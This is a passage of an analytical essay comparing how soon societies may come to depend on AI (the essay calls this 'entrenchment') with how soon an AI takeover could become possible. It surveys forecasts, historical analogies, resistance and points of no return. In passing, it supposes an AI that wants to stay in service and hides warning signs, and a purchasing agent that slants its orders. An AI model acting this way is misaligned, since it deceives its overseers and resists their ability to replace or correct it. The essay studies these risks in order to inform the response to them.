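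Lifland and colleagues extrapolated these ratings, which gave a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But a small improvement in Claude's ability could sharply raise the share of work it leads, if many tasks were just short of the line between "collaborates" and "leads".

Dangerous abilities could also emerge quickly from steady progress. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, yet a grandmaster went from expecting to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 to expecting to lose 90% ten years later. In about nine months of 2025, a series of ordinary improvements took coding agents from somewhat useful to transforming many programmers' work. If hacking, persuasion, planning and AI research all improve with general ability, AI may become dangerously good at all of them within a short period. An AI that was good enough at AI research could also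 fix its remaining weaknesses.

This argument shows that steady progress doesn't guarantee a long gap, but it doesn't show that the gap will be short. Ten years is a short time in the history of chess, but a ten-year gap would give the hospitals twice as long as they need to become dependent.

The abilities might not improve together either. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. A hospital can come to depend on an agent that does routine, checkable work, whereas a takeover requires open-ended planning against opponents who adapt. If AI continues to struggle with open-ended work, entrenchment could become possible years before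 a takeover does, even while benchmark scores rise quickly. A takeover that required AI systems to run mines and chip factories without people would come later still.

### How long people take to depend on AI

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) estimates the delay in *My AI Opinions*. His *diffusion gap* runs from the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the date when AI does at least half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure.

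He also sees an even chance that AI will surpass the greatest human experts in 90% of fields within four years of the same starting point. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive, in most cases, before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading.

This seems to favour takeover coming first, but his diffusion gap isn't quite the same as the integration lag. Hospitals can start to depend on a scheduling agent years before AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Suppose they start four years before that point, and superhuman AI capable of takeover arrives four years after it. Dependence then has eight years to develop before takeover becomes possible. If it takes ten years, takeover is possible first, but if it takes six, entrenchment happens two years before takeover is possible.

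A single organisation can come to rely on AI within months, as Anthropic did, so this limited kind of entrenchment will probably come before takeover even if the gap is short. A whole society would usually take much longer.

Alexander's main reason for expecting a shorter delay is that AI could install itself. A firm that buys computers needs technicians, security experts and specialist software, but a capable AI could connect itself to the firm's systems and train the staff to use it. If so, adoption could go much faster in the last years of the delay than in the first. His main reason for expecting a longer delay is regulation, though he notes that it has held back even the driverless-car company Waymo by only about five years.

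Other writers expect institutions to be slower. Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how fast its abilities improve. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators found a safe way to shorten them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the spread of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. If that is true of hospitals and power stations, the lag would exceed even the eight-year gap.

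The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic expects similar limits. Even an AI that designs its own successors could not bring forward an election or learn in a weekend what a drug does over decades. Doubling the speed of AI research would therefore shorten the gap but not necessarily the lag. The hospitals' staff would still retire on the same dates, and their suppliers' five-year contracts would still run their full term.

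These limits apply unevenly, however. Regulators have to approve a medicine or a driverless car, but a manager can often put an AI in charge of ordering stock without asking anyone outside the company. Entrenchment may therefore begin in jobs that people don't recognize as safety-critical until the work stops.

### When people resist

People can also lengthen the lag on purpose. Jedlička finds that gradual scenarios leave out opposition, including *countermobilisation*, in which people organise against a change and others organise to defend it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He acknowledges that neither revolt had much lasting effect. But the people AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on how studios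 could use AI.

People may act before AI becomes powerful, because they respond to what they expect. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a similar process, in which the expectation of a technological breakthrough causes enough upheaval to redirect AI development before the breakthrough happens. There are early signs of such a reaction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that its chief executive has called for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause. So far these are only proposals.

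Resistance to AI could affect whether entrenchment or takeover comes first, depending on what people oppose. If they oppose using AI in hospitals, they lengthen the integration lag, which delays entrenchment but doesn't directly delay takeover. If they oppose training more capable models, they delay takeover and may give today's models more time to become entrenched.

People already oppose both the use of AI and its development. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI. Jedlička describes hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data, both meant to halt the development of the most advanced models.

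These examples support his claim that people won't passively accept AI, but they are weaker evidence that people will stop it. He accepts that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, though he thinks they could grow, particularly if they combine with other grievances such as surveillance. The protests may have little time to grow if Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

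Governments can act quickly when a problem is visible, as they have with driverless cars. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi hit her and dragged her along the road. Within about three weeks, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, and the company then paused its driverless service nationwide. Cruise had publicly claimed that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, but this didn't prevent the suspension.

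Resistance was easy in this case. The accident happened on a public street, passengers had other ways to get home, and Waymo's driverless cars kept running in the city. A purchasing agent that slants its orders causes no public accident, and by the time anyone notices, the hospitals may have nobody else to do its work. The suspension shows that people can restrict an AI before they depend on it heavily, but not that they could do so afterwards.

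Resistance will also vary by region. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China because their laws and institutions differ. A country with strict rules might avoid entrenchment for decades, but it would still be exposed to a takeover if a company elsewhere built an AI capable of one, because every country faces that threat once the most advanced developer reaches that capability.

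Other people will defend AI. Jedlička imagines AI companies, their workers and dependent businesses forming a bloc that protects AI and encourages further dependence. The military staff who delayed replacing Claude had similar interests on a small scale. If such a bloc wins, opposition could end up strengthening AI's position, and Jedlička accepts that a defeated revolt can delay change for decades.

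His argument is a reason to expect a less regular lag than the five years in the examples, with long delays, sudden reversals and perhaps a rush to catch up, but he doesn't estimate how long the lag would be. A disaster could cause a reversal. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before people lose the ability to stop AI, some disaster or near-disaster will frighten them as much as Covid did in March 2020.

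### Responding as problems emerge

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, is more optimistic about the slow route in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. By the time a sudden takeover is apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas gradual disempowerment gives people time to watch it happen, understand it better than they can today, and use AI to help correct it. He therefore thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. He also doubts that the few people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful AI advisers warned them.

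Several replies question whether people who see the problem would still be able to fix it. Kulveit points out that formal authority can outlast real power. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Another commenter notes that people who lose their wages and live on investments or state payments have less to fall back on when something goes wrong. Someone who loses their savings can recover by working, but a pensioner who loses their pension may have no other income.

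Leaders might also fail to cooperate, even if cooperation would benefit all of them, because they would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Some might accept a deal that makes them rich and powerful for life and leaves their AI in charge afterwards. Those who refused could lose ground to those who accepted. One respondent questions whether truthful AI advisers would solve this, since political leaders already appoint and listen to bad advisers.

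A third commenter thinks the example of the king supports the opposite conclusion, because the monarchs noticed they were losing power. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew what could happen if they refused. This fits Jedlička's view that people fight over such changes, although the kings mostly lost despite seeing the threat.

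Davidson is discussing AI that isn't deliberately seeking power, so his optimism doesn't apply to deliberate entrenchment. An AI that wants to stay in service has a reason to hide the warning signs people would need. Even without concealment, people need enough time between noticing the problem and losing the ability to solve it. If the hospitals discover in 2031 that by 2033 they will be unable to manage without their agent, and training new schedulers takes five years, they have noticed three years too late.

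### The last date for acting

Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that forecasters should focus on the *point of no return*, when people can no longer significantly reduce the risk. It may come years before AI visibly controls anything. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and other developers are about to build their own. In another, propaganda tools have made public debate so tribal that nobody can persuade governments to take the risk seriously, even though AI isn't yet very capable in other ways.

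His remaining example is closest to entrenchment. In it, weak, narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing AI down or keeping it out of powerful positions. These systems don't have to be misaligned or able to take over themselves to make people unwilling to stop the development of later systems that are. Well before any particular AI is entrenched, partial integration could therefore make it too late to prevent a sudden takeover.

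Alexander uses "point of no return" for a later date, when people no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate humanity. He thinks there is an even chance of reaching it within ten years of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thinks it probably requires either superhuman AI that has spread widely, or a much stronger superintelligence that has spread to some unknown extent. On this view, a sudden takeover may also have to wait for people to integrate AI, so it and gradual entrenchment may be complete at about the same time. In his most likely scenario, AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s, and the point of no return comes around then or in the early 2040s.

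Someone deciding when to act needs to know the latest date they can start, which is the date of the outcome minus the time needed to prevent it. In the short-gap case, with the full five-year lag, takeover becomes possible in 2030 and entrenchment arrives in 2033. Suppose governments could prevent takeover by spending one year agreeing on a pause, but would need five years to train staff and build alternatives to prevent entrenchment. They would have to start working against entrenchment by 2028 and against takeover by 2029, even though takeover could come first.

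Kokotajlo adds that people's influence could fade over several years rather than end on a single day, and that the decline may already have begun. At the hospitals, an important part of that decline might come when the last person who knows how to train a new scheduler retires, even if the agent does nothing wrong that year.
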